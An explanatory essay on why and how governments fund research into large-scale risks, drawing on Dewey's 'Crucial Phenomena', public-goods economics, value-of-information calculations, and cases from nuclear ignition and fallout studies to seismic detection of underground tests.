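# Public funding of research on societal-scale risks: the cases since 1942 and their lessons for choosing what to study

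## What is being paid for: knowledge about large risks as a public good

Societal-scale risks are dangers that could harm a whole society or all of humanity, such as nuclear war, a pandemic or the loss of human control over artificial intelligence (AI). Since the 1940s, governments and foundations have paid scientists to investigate questions such as whether radioactive fallout accumulates in people, whether soot from burning cities would cool the climate, and whether anyone can keep advanced AI under control. Some of the answers reached officials who had a decision to make, while others came too late or came in time but had no effect.

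Public money has paid for research, monitoring and assessment. Research, in the narrow sense, produces new findings. Monitoring measures the same quantity repeatedly over years or decades. For example, a long series of carbon dioxide readings from one place shows a trend that a single reading cannot. An assessment gathers existing research to answer decision-makers' questions, and need not produce new findings. A research project may end without an answer. A monitoring programme that loses its budget for two years has a gap in its record that later funding cannot fill. An assessment may be correct but arrive too late to inform the decision.

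### Dewey's "Crucial Phenomena"

Daniel Dewey, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made a general case for paying for such work in "Crucial Phenomena", a prize-winning entry in the Foundational Questions Institute's 2014 essay contest. Aguirre, Foster and Merali published an enhanced version in *How Should Humanity Steer the Future?* (2016).

Dewey begins with Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs who used to ask colleagues what the important problems in their field were, and then why they were not working on them. An individual may have a decent excuse, such as having no grant or the wrong training, but Dewey argues that a society has none, because it awards the grants and trains the people.

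Dewey defines a crucial phenomenon as an empirical regularity that plays a key role in how humanity's actions determine whether its future is "Large" or "Small". Size is duration multiplied by breadth, where breadth is roughly the quantity of resources humans control at a given time. Plate tectonics does not qualify, since a different arrangement of continents would probably not change how long humanity lasts or how far it spreads. The expansion rate of the universe does, because it limits how much matter humans could ever reach. Dewey separates fixed limits like this one from phenomena that make different human choices lead to very different outcomes. Whether an engineered virus could kill everyone is a fact of the second, more useful kind, because it determines what happens after somebody decides to build one. He describes this as a game in which Humanity picks its actions and Nature picks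 the facts, and research gives Humanity a glimpse of Nature's move.

Dewey ranks the candidates for funding by the estimated size of their impact and by how soon people will need the answer to make decisions. He also wants the answer to be attainable; as Hamming put it, one must "have an attack" on a problem. In an exchange with another contestant, he applied these tests and said he would speed up epidemiology before theoretical physics, because pandemics were a growing danger and nothing urgent depended on the physics.

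Dewey also wants the knowledge to be reliable and the public to be able to verify it. A government that restricts a technology for everyone needs grounds that outsiders can check. Dewey regards the scientific community as the institution that supplies such knowledge, so he recommends that governments invest in science on crucial phenomena.

Dewey's first example is accidents from biological engineering. The historical record suggests that natural mutation rarely if ever produces an organism able to wipe out humanity. Dewey considers two explanations. Perhaps very few such organisms are possible, or perhaps many are possible and evolution cannot easily produce them, while an engineer could. If only the second explanation is true, laboratory work carries a danger that the historical record does not show.

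The other example is how fast AI will improve and how susceptible it is to misuse, which for Dewey includes accidental misuse by well-meaning people. He gives three reasons to expect sudden jumps. First, an ability may need several ingredients, and if one lags, the others can develop far beyond the required level, so the ability improves suddenly when the last one arrives. Second, a system that could learn as children do, from books and other cultural products, would quickly pick up skills that nobody had yet automated. Third, AI might come to do AI research, which would speed up further progress. In 2014, Dewey thought the biological question was plausibly more urgent, since engineers were already making novel harmful agents while AI still looked far from such jumps. Public money later reached the biological question largely through biodefence and virus research, and foundations and then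 governments took up the AI question.

### How much depends on the distant future

The first half of the essay is moral philosophy. Dewey assumes that value adds up, so that more of a good thing is better without quickly diminishing returns; that when a thing exists does not affect its intrinsic worth; and that the future after 2100 could contain vastly more good things than the decades before it. From these premises he derives the rule "aim for Large", which means maximising the probability that humanity's future is Large instead of Small. He modelled it on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Dewey prefers to speak of duration and resources because they are easier to define than "potential for desirable development". He admits that a Large future can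 be worthless, for instance if machines with no inner experience replace humans and control a galaxy.

Without the premises, the definition no longer holds, since "crucial" means crucial to size, and the ranking changes too. For Dewey, a disease that kills everyone is incomparably worse than one that kills a tenth of humanity, because it also removes every later generation. A finance ministry that counts only people now alive would consider it about ten times as bad, and would then often prefer to study the smaller disaster, which is usually more likely.

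The recommendation to fund the research still holds. Both of Dewey's examples threaten people alive today, and a government has reason to find out whether a laboratory accident could start a pandemic, whatever its view of the distant future. In *Boosting R&D spending on extreme risks will make Britain safer*, written as Britain's Covid lockdown eased, Ord, Mercer and colleagues made a similar present-day case, based on national resilience and the country's standing in science. They asked for money for metagenomic sequencing, a technique that reads the DNA of every organism in a patient's sample and compares it with known pathogens, and suggested a £3 million prize for software that would make the output useful to clinicians. They also asked for more technical research on AI safety and on long-range forecasting.

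Their evidence that the field is short of money is weaker than their examples. They cite Toby Ord's estimate that the world spends about $100 million on reducing existential risk, less than people spend on ice cream in a year, but a small total does not show that the next million would be well spent. Their main example, the Oxford vaccine, better supports a narrower point, that the vaccine depended on decades of earlier research that no amount of money could have replaced in the spring of 2020.

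So a government can accept Dewey's conclusion and reject his philosophy, though it will probably spend less, and on a different list of hazards. Neither version of the argument explains why the government should be the one to pay. Dewey writes that it should pay "as a public good", but he does not give the economic argument.

### Why markets underpay

The modern theory of public goods dates from 1954, when Paul Samuelson published "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure". He later described it as a mathematical exposition of ideas that Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers had worked on for some 75 years. *Fifty Years after Samuelson's "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure"* (2009) recounts that the paper was two and a half pages long, used the term "collective consumption goods", and drew strong criticism but still led to a large body of research.

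A public good, as now defined, is non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others, and non-excludable, meaning that nobody can easily shut out those who have not paid. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the four possible combinations of rivalry and excludability. An oil reserve is rival and excludable, which makes it an ordinary private good. Ocean fish are rival, but it is hard to stop people from catching them. Academic journals are non-rival, but a publisher can restrict access to those who pay. A stable climate and the eradication of a disease are public goods because they are both non-rival and non-excludable.

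The rule for how much of a public good to buy differs from the rule for bread. With bread, each buyer compares the price of one more loaf with what that loaf is worth to him. With a public good everyone consumes the same unit, so a society should keep buying until the sum of what all its members would pay for one more unit equals the cost of that unit:

v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ = marginal cost

Each v is one person's valuation. A market does not collect the sum of these valuations, because each person does best by keeping quiet about his own and letting the others pay, which is the free-rider problem.

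Knowledge fits the definition of a public good better than most things do, and Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, gave three reasons why private firms will do too little research. The outcome is uncertain, and a firm cannot insure itself against failure, because a researcher with such a policy would have little reason to succeed. The result is hard to own, since any customer who buys it can copy it at almost no cost and resell it. And information is indivisible, meaning that a finding costs the same to produce whether one factory uses it or a thousand.

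Selling information also runs into what Arrow called a fundamental paradox. A buyer cannot tell what a piece of information is worth until he has it, and by then he has acquired it without paying. Patents help a little, but the efficient price of an existing finding is the cost of passing it on, which is close to zero. The more successfully a firm charges for its discovery, the fewer people use it. Firms underinvest most in basic research, because its results are used mainly in other research and their value is the hardest to predict. Arrow concluded that government, or some other body not guided by profit and loss, would have to finance research if society was to get the right amount.

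Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, revisited his 1959 paper, which argued that a firm can seldom predict which product a basic discovery will serve, so only companies with many lines of business can hope to use whatever turns up. Nearly fifty years later he still agreed with most of it, but he had come to dislike explaining public laboratories as a remedy for "market failure", because one institution doing badly doesn't prove that another does well. He favored universities because they are under much stronger pressure than companies to make their findings fully public, which he thought mattered because a field advances through many people pursuing competing ideas. For the same reason, he worried that patents on scientific findings let the holder decide who may work on the problem next.

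*Funding a Revolution* (1999), a National Academies study of US government support for computing research, also emphasizes that open research guides and complements private research instead of competing with it, and that it trains scientists and engineers whom industry later hires.

Nelson and Arrow were thinking mostly of research that might lead to a product, but research on hazards often doesn't. If a study shows that a feared accident cannot happen, everyone can drop a precaution, and no company can charge for that benefit. The company best placed to investigate may also be the one whose sales would suffer from the answer. The case for outside funding is therefore stronger for research on hazards than for most of the fields for which economists developed it.

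### Why states underpay as well

Countries face the same problem as firms. Suppose an answer would cost 20 units to find and would save the world 80 in losses, shared equally among ten countries. Together they would have a net gain of 60. But each would save only 8, so no single country will pay the 20, and each has reason to wait for another to pay.

A large country can break the deadlock. If one state would receive half the benefit, it would gain 40, so it would pay the whole cost of 20 itself and the others would benefit without paying. Blomquist and colleagues use the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for actors in this position. This incentive to pay alone may help to explain why American agencies funded so much of the early work on nuclear and atmospheric dangers. A weakness of this arrangement is that the country that pays also chooses what to study.

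How serious a problem free-riding is depends on how individual contributions combine. Some public goods need only one success. Once one laboratory has shown how to verify that a piece of software behaves as specified, everyone can use the method. Most factual questions about hazards are like this, and one rich sponsor is enough. Disease surveillance is only as good as its weakest member, because an outbreak that one country misses can reach all the others, so it makes sense for a rich state to pay for other countries' monitoring. Other efforts, such as common safety standards, need broad participation, because firms may otherwise move to wherever the rules are lightest. Blomquist and colleagues take these categories from the general literature on public goods and identify AI safety work that fits each one.

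Rivalry between states makes the problem worse. A state may hold back from safety research because it fears that a competitor will put the same money into weapons or economic advantage, even though both would be better off if both invested in safety. This fear of falling behind gives a country a reason not to do its share beyond the ordinary free-rider's hope that someone else will do the work.

### Where the label fails

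A pure public good is equally available to every member of the community. *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, a chapter on the theory, describes this condition as highly restrictive, and research on large risks often does not meet it.

A classified finding about weapons is a club good: a second official can read it without using it up, but the government that holds it excludes everyone else. It also fails Dewey's demand for public verification, because citizens must take the conclusion on trust from a body that may have a stake in it. Secret research can still be worth funding. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, holds that the test for public investment is net public value, and that publicly funded work need not always enter the public domain. Sometimes giving the rights to whoever did the research is the surest way to get it used. But anyone who defends secret research has to show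 its net public value directly, because the argument about free access does not apply.

Some knowledge is useful mainly to one firm. A developer that wants to know why its own product gives customers bad advice has a strong reason to pay for the answer, and a grant would only replace money it would have spent anyway. The same is true of a plant operator who studies the quirks of one particular reactor. Public funding makes sense for findings that apply to other people's systems, or for research on harm to people who are not customers. One project often produces both private and public benefits, and the firm has an interest in describing them all as public.

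Findings that help attackers are the biggest problem for the theory, because the rule for public goods adds up everyone's valuation on the assumption that more access does no harm. If a paper explains how to make a virus spread more easily, some readers will use it to build defences, but a few might use it to build the virus, which would harm everyone else. Knowledge is easy to share and, for the same reason, impossible to take back. Dewey's first example has this problem, because an experiment that reveals how dangerous an engineered organism could be may also show how to make one.

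AI safety raises all these difficulties at once. Blomquist and colleagues are most confident in calling the knowledge that safety research produces, and the protection that follows from it, public goods. They do not apply the term to inputs such as computing power, research funds and specialist staff, which are both rival and excludable. A researcher who works for one laboratory, for example, is not working for another. Specific tools fall in between, because a state or company can withhold them for advantage even where sharing them would make everyone safer.

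The paper also distinguishes between safety work that researchers can do without making AI more capable and safety work that they cannot. Incident response procedures, audit tools and shutdown mechanisms are of the first kind. Alignment research, the effort to make AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend, is much harder to separate from capability. So are methods that make a system more dependable, because a more dependable system is also more useful. Sharing such results means sharing capability, which a government may refuse to do with a rival. The paper also warns that companies can describe ordinary product improvements as safety advances.

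Their other worry is about responsibility. A handful of companies and states build the most advanced systems, and there is a straightforward moral argument that they should pay to make those systems safe. If safety becomes a global public good that everybody ought to provide, that duty no longer falls on them in particular. Poorer countries may also be bound by safety rules that slow their development and that they had little part in writing. These are serious points, but they bear more on who should pay than on whether the research is worth doing. The paper relies on theory and on parallels with climate change and vaccines to argue that too little safety work gets done, and it does not measure the shortfall.

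### What an answer is worth

Arrow doubted that there was a much better way to decide how much to spend on research than to estimate future returns from past ones. But there are no past returns for a catastrophe that has never happened. Another method, from decision theory, is to estimate the value of information, which is how much the expected loss from a decision falls when the answer is known beforehand.

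Suppose a hazard is real with probability p = 0.1. If it is real and nobody prevents it, it causes a loss of L = 1,000. A government can pay C to prevent it with certainty, but must decide before it knows whether the hazard is real.

Without research it has two options. It can pay C, or it can do nothing and accept an expected loss of pL = 100. It picks the cheaper, so its expected cost is min(C, pL). Now suppose a perfect study tells it the truth first. Nine times in ten the hazard turns out to be imaginary and the government pays nothing. One time in ten the hazard is real, and the government pays for prevention, or bears the loss if that is cheaper. Its expected cost is now p · min(C, L). The study is worth the difference:

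value = min(C, pL) − p · min(C, L)

If C = 200, for instance, the government would do nothing without the study, at an expected cost of 100. With the study, it would pay 200 one time in ten, an expected cost of 20. The government should therefore be willing to pay up to 80 for the study.

Real studies make mistakes. Suppose a study detects 80% of real hazards and wrongly flags 10% of imaginary ones. The probability of an alarm is then 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17. After an alarm, the hazard is real with probability 0.08/0.17, or about 47%, so the expected loss without precautions is about 471. After an all-clear, the probability is 0.02/0.83, or about 2.4%, and the expected loss is about 24. If precautions cost C = 200, the government should pay for them only after an alarm. The expected cost is then 0.17 × 200 = 34 for precautions plus 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 for missed disasters, or 54 in total.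 Without the study it would be 100, so the study is worth 100 − 54 = 46.

| Cost of prevention, C | Best choice without research | Value of a perfect answer | Value of the imperfect study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Prevent | 4.5 | 0 |
| 60 | Prevent | 54 | 29.8 |
| 100 | Either | 90 | 63 |
| 200 | Do nothing | 80 | 46 |
| 1,200 | Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

Both kinds of study are worth most at C = 100, where prevention costs as much as the expected loss and the government has no reason to prefer either choice without a study. At C = 5, prevention is so cheap that the government should simply pay for it. A perfect answer would save only 4.5, and the imperfect study is worth nothing, because the expected loss after an all-clear is 24, which still exceeds 5, and the government would pay anyway. At C = 1,200, prevention costs more than the disaster, so no answer could change the choice.

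A study that reports after a decision has been made is worth nothing to that decision, however good the science. If there is an even chance that the perfect study at C = 200 will report too late, its value drops from 80 to 40. A cruder study that is sure to be on time is worth 46, so it is the better choice. Assessments are valuable for the same reason. They may leave the specialists' estimate of p unchanged, but they can get it to decision-makers in time to be used.

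Dewey's two tests cover part of this. The size of the impact corresponds to L, and the nearness of the decision affects whether the answer can come in time. He has no test for how closely balanced the decision is, an omission that matters most under his own premises. If the whole future of humanity is at stake, L is nearly unlimited and prevention is the right choice at any ordinary cost. The value of a perfect answer then stops growing with L and stays at C(1 − p), the expected saving on unnecessary precautions. An enormous stake is therefore a reason to take the precaution at once, and research on whether the hazard is real is worth at most the cost of that precaution.

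That holds only if a precaution exists. Dewey conceded that, even with a full understanding of the danger from AI, it was unclear what appealing policies anyone could adopt. In such a case, research into lowering C, the cost of prevention, is more valuable. At C = 1,200 a perfect answer about the hazard was worth nothing, but a method that lowered C to 50 would be worth 50, since the government could then spend 50 to avoid an expected loss of 100. Much alignment research is of this kind, because it is an attempt to invent the precaution.

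The weak point of the calculation is p. Nelson came to think that he and Arrow had been too comfortable with tidy probabilities, because in many cases of innovation nobody had imagined the path that events took. Probabilities are at least as hard to assign for a new hazard. If one expert puts p at 0.001 and another at 0.1, the expected loss in the example is either 1 or 100, and at C = 60 they will disagree about both whether to prevent the hazard and what a study is worth. Arrow suggested starting any inquiry with a wide variety of studies, when nobody can yet say which line of work is best, and dropping the less promising ones as results come in. Funders can reject some proposals before any study starts, because an answer is worth nothing at any p if it cannot arrive before the decision or if the hazard would cost more to prevent than to suffer.

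## 1942 to 1963: atmospheric ignition, fallout and the detection of nuclear tests

Between 1942 and 1963 the United States paid scientists to answer three questions raised by its own nuclear weapons: whether an explosion could ignite the atmosphere, how much radioactive fallout the world's people could absorb, and whether anyone could tell an underground test from an earthquake. The agencies that built and tested the weapons provided most of the money and employed many of the scientists.

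### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In July 1942 the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer gathered a small group of theorists in Berkeley, California, to study how a nuclear weapon would work. Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski were among them, according to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023). Teller was already interested in a much larger weapon, in which a fission bomb would heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fused. At the same meeting Konopinski proposed trying tritium, an even heavier form. But a bomb that could start fusion in deuterium might also start it in the nitrogen of the air, and the heat might spread the reaction around the planet.

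Arthur Compton, who directed the project's laboratory in Chicago, said it would be better to live under the Nazis than to risk igniting the atmosphere, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. Teller took his calculations to Bethe and other colleagues, who concluded that the atmosphere would not ignite. Bethe told the story in a 1991 interview, which Scientific American published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

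The best-known version of the argument is Los Alamos report LA-602, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, which Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote in August 1946. It compares two rates. When two nitrogen nuclei fuse they release energy, which heats the surrounding air and may cause more fusion. Meanwhile the hot nuclei pass energy to electrons, and the electrons radiate it away. Air is so transparent to this radiation that most of it simply leaves. The reaction can spread only if each newly heated region gains energy faster than it loses it, so the authors calculated a safety factor:

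safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy gain

If the factor is above 1, the reaction dies out.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so where the authors were unsure, they chose assumptions that overstated the danger. They assumed that nuclei would react whenever they touched, which gave the nitrogen nucleus an effective target area of about 2 barns (a unit of area used in nuclear physics). In experiments that fired neutrons at nitrogen, the figure had peaked at about an eighth of a barn. Even so, the calculated energy losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The safety factor, the ratio of losses to gains, shrank as the air got hotter, falling to about 1.6 just above 10 million electron volts, a temperature of more than 100 billion degrees.

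The authors then asked whether a bomb could heat enough air to that temperature. The products of the reaction would escape from a small pocket of hot air before sharing their energy, so the bomb would have to heat a sphere of air about 57 metres in radius. A fission bomb would need to burn about 1,500 tonnes of material completely and put all the energy into the air, when in practice at most about 1% would go there. The Nagasaki bomb fissioned roughly a kilogram. A hydrogen bomb might be more dangerous, because it would lose less of its energy as radiation. But in a large enough mass of hot air, the escaping radiation would collide with electrons and carry off still more of their energy, which the authors expected to quench the reaction.

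"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" is less certain at the end than at the beginning. It does not rule out a more complicated way for the air to burn. It also says that a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might still contaminate the whole world, and it calls further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

The theorists were right about the atmosphere. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, at the Livermore weapons laboratory, calculated that no explosion could make the Earth's air or oceans detonate. The theorists had settled the matter among themselves before the first test in July 1945, although LA-602 is dated thirteen months after the test.

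Nobody outside the project could check its conclusions about atmospheric ignition. Konopinski and Teller were assessing the safety of a hydrogen bomb that they were also trying to design. In October 1945 Teller wrote to Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test, when the conclusions rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. Teller had a reason to say this, because he was arguing that the next bomb would be safe. But if he was right, the project had accepted more uncertainty in 1945 than anyone outside it knew. In March 1946 Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate who worked on high pressures, wrote to Bethe about a planned underwater test. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but he thought the argument for running even a slight risk of such a disaster looked very weak to an outsider. He feared that the public would turn against science if it learned how thin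 the evidence was.

A sponsor that judges the risks of its own project has a conflict of interest. The people who understand a new hazard best are often the ones who want to go ahead, and others are harmed if they are wrong. Pessimistic assumptions help with quantities that the assessors know they are unsure of, such as the reactivity of nitrogen, but not with a mechanism that nobody on the team has thought of. A critic with no stake in the project is more useful for that. The conflict of interest was fairly mild for atmospheric ignition, which would have killed the physicists along with everyone else. It was more serious for fallout, because most of the people exposed had no part in the tests.

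### Fallout: Projects Gabriel and Sunshine

At Los Alamos, Reines (1947) made an early estimate of how many atomic bombs it would take to contaminate the air, in *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere*. Two years later the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that had taken over the weapons programme, began Project Gabriel to study the long-range hazard from a large number of bombs. Its main conclusion was that strontium-90 would set the limit on that number. Fission produces a lot of this isotope, which has a half-life of about 29 years and behaves chemically like calcium. It falls on pasture, passes through cows into milk, and ends up in bone.

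In 1952 the AEC contracted the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked mainly for the Air Force, to study Gabriel independently. A conference at RAND the following summer led to Project Sunshine and to RAND's *Worldwide Effects of Atomic Weapons* (1953), which the AEC and the Air Force paid for. The review was independent of Gabriel's staff, though the AEC sponsored both.

The RAND group assumed that the body cannot tell one isotope of strontium from another. A person who grows up in a contaminated environment should then have the two kinds in the same proportion as the surroundings:

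strontium-90 in bone ÷ natural strontium in bone = strontium-90 in surroundings ÷ natural strontium in surroundings

This rule let the group calculate how many megatons would produce a chosen level in bone. *Worldwide Effects of Atomic Weapons* states that nobody knew the size of a damaging dose, so the group did not say what level would cause harm. The resulting "megaton limit" therefore depended on a judgement about how much contamination was acceptable, which physics could not determine. The report dealt with radioactivity and said little about other long-range effects. Serious research on whether smoke from burning cities would cool the climate began only in the 1980s.

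Like LA-602, the RAND study was meant to err on the side of danger. It assumed that bombs would explode high up and that almost none of the debris would fall close to the explosion, which left more to spread around the world. But it overestimated how much natural strontium the soil held. Natural strontium dilutes the radioactive kind, so when there is less of it, the same fallout produces a higher proportion of strontium-90 in bone, and fewer bombs are needed to reach the limit. The preface to RAND's later unclassified version noted that some newer findings raised the limit and others lowered it. The latest figure, from the AEC commissioner Willard Libby, was lower than the one in 1953, so the overestimate of natural strontium had outweighed the study's cautious assumptions.

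Only measurements could settle such questions. To help point the main programme in the right direction, the AEC hired a group at the University of Chicago to analyse a few dozen samples quickly, and by December 1953 the group had analysed about 100, according to *RAND Sunshine Project* (1953). The group reported results in "Sunshine units", each equal to 2.2 disintegrations of strontium-90 per minute per gram of calcium, or a thousandth of the level then considered the permissible maximum. The scientists also planned a sampling programme around Castle, the series of large hydrogen bomb tests due in 1954. Measurements over the following years showed that strontium-90 was reaching human bone worldwide, at levels well below the permissible maximum, and that young children had more of it than adults because their skeletons were still growing.

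Bones from children were therefore the most useful samples and the hardest to get. On 18 January 1955 the AEC held a secret meeting about the shortage. Libby told the meeting that "if anybody knows how to do a good job of body snatching", that person would really be serving the country, according to *In 1950's U.S. Collected Human Tissue to Monitor Atomic Tests* (1995), a New York Times report based on documents that the government released forty years later. The documents also show that the commission's members knew their legal and ethical position was doubtful. The Houston Press points out that scientists could not ask families for permission because the study was secret. IFLScience's *Project Sunshine* puts the total at more than 1,500 samples from around the world, many of them from dead babies, and adds that some researchers claimed they wanted to measure natural radium.

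Asking openly would probably have worked. Starting in 1958, a citizens' committee in St. Louis asked parents to send in their children's baby teeth, which also hold strontium-90, and received hundreds of thousands. Teeth are easier to give up than bones and fall out years after the exposure, so they could not have replaced every sample. But the survey's success makes it hard to argue that the science required deception.

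Secrecy also damaged the AEC's credibility at the time. In March 1954 fallout from Bravo, a 15-megaton test in the Castle series, landed on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. The AEC published a report on fallout the following February, and many critics dismissed it as a biased defence of testing, as Richards and Zavales (1996) recount in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*. The AEC ran the tests and was also the main source of data about the harm they did, so outsiders could not tell whether its interests had biased its findings.

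The damage lasted. President Clinton set up an Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments in 1994. In its final report, which covered far more than Sunshine, the committee judged that the radiation probably did less physical harm than the harm done by the secrecy and by later failures to be honest about it (AIP, *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments*, 1995). Even with government help, the committee could not recover the whole story. In *The Records of Our Past*, it described gaps of several years in the fallout files of the AEC's Division of Biology and Medicine.

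The strontium research helped give the campaign against testing a scientific basis, but the final pressure for a ban came partly from concern about another isotope, iodine-131, which also reaches people through milk. After the large American and Soviet test series of 1961 and 1962, several scientists warned that iodine-131 had reached dangerous levels. Richards and Zavales count the rise in fallout that year among the reasons American support for a ban on atmospheric tests grew.

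### Telling a test from an earthquake

A ban on testing raised the new question of how to detect cheating by either side. Tests in the air leave radioactive debris, and tests in the ocean make sound waves that travel a long way through the water. Underground tests are harder to detect because they may leave no evidence except a tremor. In September 1957 the United States carried out Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton explosion and the first underground test to fully contain its radioactive products.

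American, Soviet and British scientists met in Geneva in July and August 1958, at the Conference of Experts, to decide what a monitoring system could achieve. They had data from only one underground nuclear test, Rainier. They accepted only one way of identifying an explosion, which was by the direction in which the ground first moved. An explosion pushes the rock outwards on all sides, so the ground should rise first at every distant station, whereas an earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so the ground should drop first at some stations.

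The two sides disagreed about how many stations this would take. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts. Two American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 stations to detect and identify 90% of events as large as a one-kiloton explosion. The conference settled on a British compromise of 160 to 170 land posts and ten ships, which the British expected to identify 90% of events equivalent to five kilotons or more.

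That agreement lasted about four months. In January 1959 the American negotiators told the Soviet negotiators that new tests in Nevada had shown that explosions were harder to identify than the experts had believed, and that the threshold for identifying them was closer to 20 kilotons than to 5. Soon afterwards Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, suggested that a state could hide a test by setting off the bomb in a very large cavity, which might weaken the signal by a factor of as much as 300.

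The State Department asked the White House for help, and James Killian, the president's science adviser, appointed a Panel on Seismic Improvement under the physicist Lloyd Berkner. The panel had to find ways to improve the Geneva system without adding staffed control posts, because their number was part of the bargain with the Soviet Union. A seismologist free to choose might have started with something else, such as the structure of the Earth or earthquake prediction.

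In its *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement* (1959), which the State Department later published, the panel offered four proposals:

- analysing the slow waves that travel along the Earth's surface, which it thought could identify at least a quarter of the earthquakes equivalent to five kilotons or more
- placing unstaffed stations 170 kilometres apart between the main posts in earthquake regions
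- giving each post 100 seismometers instead of 10, to make weak signals 1.5 to 2.5 times clearer against the background noise
- lowering instruments several thousand feet into boreholes, which might improve the detection of small signals about tenfold

The panel also studied ways to hide a test. *Memorandum From Berkner to Killian* (1959) called a specially designed chamber the most promising, but the panel estimated that it would probably weaken the signal about tenfold, far less than Latter had feared.

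The panel's most lasting advice was about money. Before 1960 the field had received about $0.7 million a year in national support. The panel proposed roughly $18 million a year for seismology and another $12 million a year for two years for test explosions. The *Memorandum for Killian* (1959) lists among the panel's recommendations a single, centrally directed programme that would draw on university, private and government laboratories and be reviewed by a committee of scientists. The Advanced Research Projects Agency, part of the Defense Department, took this on as Project Vela Uniform. By 1970 spending on seismology had reached $202 million, according to the National Academies' *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997).

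The money soon produced useful results. Earlier estimates, based on records from 1932 and 1936, put the number of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75, the magnitude Americans then expected from a test of about 20 kilotons, at about 100 a year. By 1962 better data had lowered the estimate to about 40, and the American government expected only 10 to 15 of these to remain unidentified. It reduced its demand for inspections on Soviet territory from 20 a year to 8 or 10. The Soviet government offered 2 or 3 and would not go higher, even after the United States came down to 7 early in 1963.

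The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, as well as any other explosion that spread radioactive debris beyond the borders of the state responsible. It allowed contained underground tests and had no provisions for monitoring or inspection, since each side expected to watch the other with its own instruments. To win over the Joint Chiefs of Staff, President Kennedy promised an extensive programme of underground tests and better detection. Over the next three decades the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow weapons development.

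The best method of telling explosions from earthquakes, which was to compare their surface waves, came too late for the negotiators. Explosions produce much weaker surface waves than earthquakes of comparable size. In 1963 a study of more than 100 earthquakes and 35 explosions found that most of the earthquakes made surface waves five to ten times larger than the biggest from any explosion of comparable size. First motion, on which the whole Geneva system relied, proved very unreliable because background noise often hid it. The Berkner panel had put surface waves first on its list in January 1959, but researchers needed a larger set of records to show how well the method worked.

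Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests to the standard the United States had wanted in 1963. Earlier progress would have removed one of the main objections to a complete ban, but probably not all of them. The Soviet government regarded inspections as a cover for spying, and Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate, where support for a complete ban looked too weak.

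### The seismograph network

The most valuable product of Vela Uniform was the Worldwide Standardized Seismograph Network, a by-product of the treaty work. Before the network, seismologists in different countries used different instruments, many of them badly calibrated, and seldom saw each other's paper records. The US Coast and Geodetic Survey built the network with Vela money, beginning with 123 stations. Each station had the same six seismometers and an accurate clock, and marked every record with a calibration signal, so scientists could directly compare tremors recorded in Chile and Japan. A centre in Washington sent microfilm copies of the records to researchers in the United States and abroad.

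The network had a large effect on earth science. According to the National Academies' *The Worldwide Standardized Seismograph Network*, the number of earthquakes that seismologists routinely located and the precision of the locations both rose three- to fivefold in the 1960s. Plotted on a map, the earthquakes formed narrow belts that traced the edges of the Earth's moving plates. The records also showed which way the rock had slipped in each earthquake. Inconsistent results about the direction of slip fell from about 20% to less than 1%, and the directions along cracks in the ocean floor matched the predictions of plate tectonics, then a new and disputed theory. These advances, which were not part of the Berkner panel's instructions, happened because the network recorded every earthquake, including the thousands that did not interest the treaty negotiators, and because anyone in the field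 could use the data.

A sponsor with a narrow purpose may stop paying once it has what it needs. By 1967 the network had cost some $18 million to set up, of which Vela had paid about $9 million, American institutions more than $2.7 million, and foreign ones perhaps $6.5 million. Running it cost less than $1 million a year, but when the Defense Department withdrew, no other agency took over the full cost. The National Science Foundation kept the foreign stations going with partial grants, but by the mid-1970s three-quarters of the stations had not had a maintenance visit for five years, and the quality of the records was falling. The National Academies asked for at least $860,000 a year to operate, maintain and upgrade the network.

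### Who asked, and who could check

| Question | Who asked | Who could check the answer | When the answer came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric ignition | Physicists in the bomb project | Their colleagues in the project | Before the first test; the 1946 report came after it |
| Fallout | The AEC, which ran the tests | At first only people with clearance; later, outside scientists with their own samples | After large tests had begun, before the 1963 treaty |
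| Detection of underground tests | Diplomats and the White House | Seismologists in many countries | Partly before the treaty; the best method arrived too late |

Outside checking helped correct an error in the third case. After the Rainier test, the AEC announced that instruments had picked up the explosion no more than 250 miles (400 kilometres) away, which would have made a test ban look impossible to enforce. Seismologists knew this was wrong and protested, and the agency raised the figure to 3,700 kilometres because of a reading in Alaska. A similar mistake about strontium in children's bones could have gone uncorrected for years, because the samples and results were secret.

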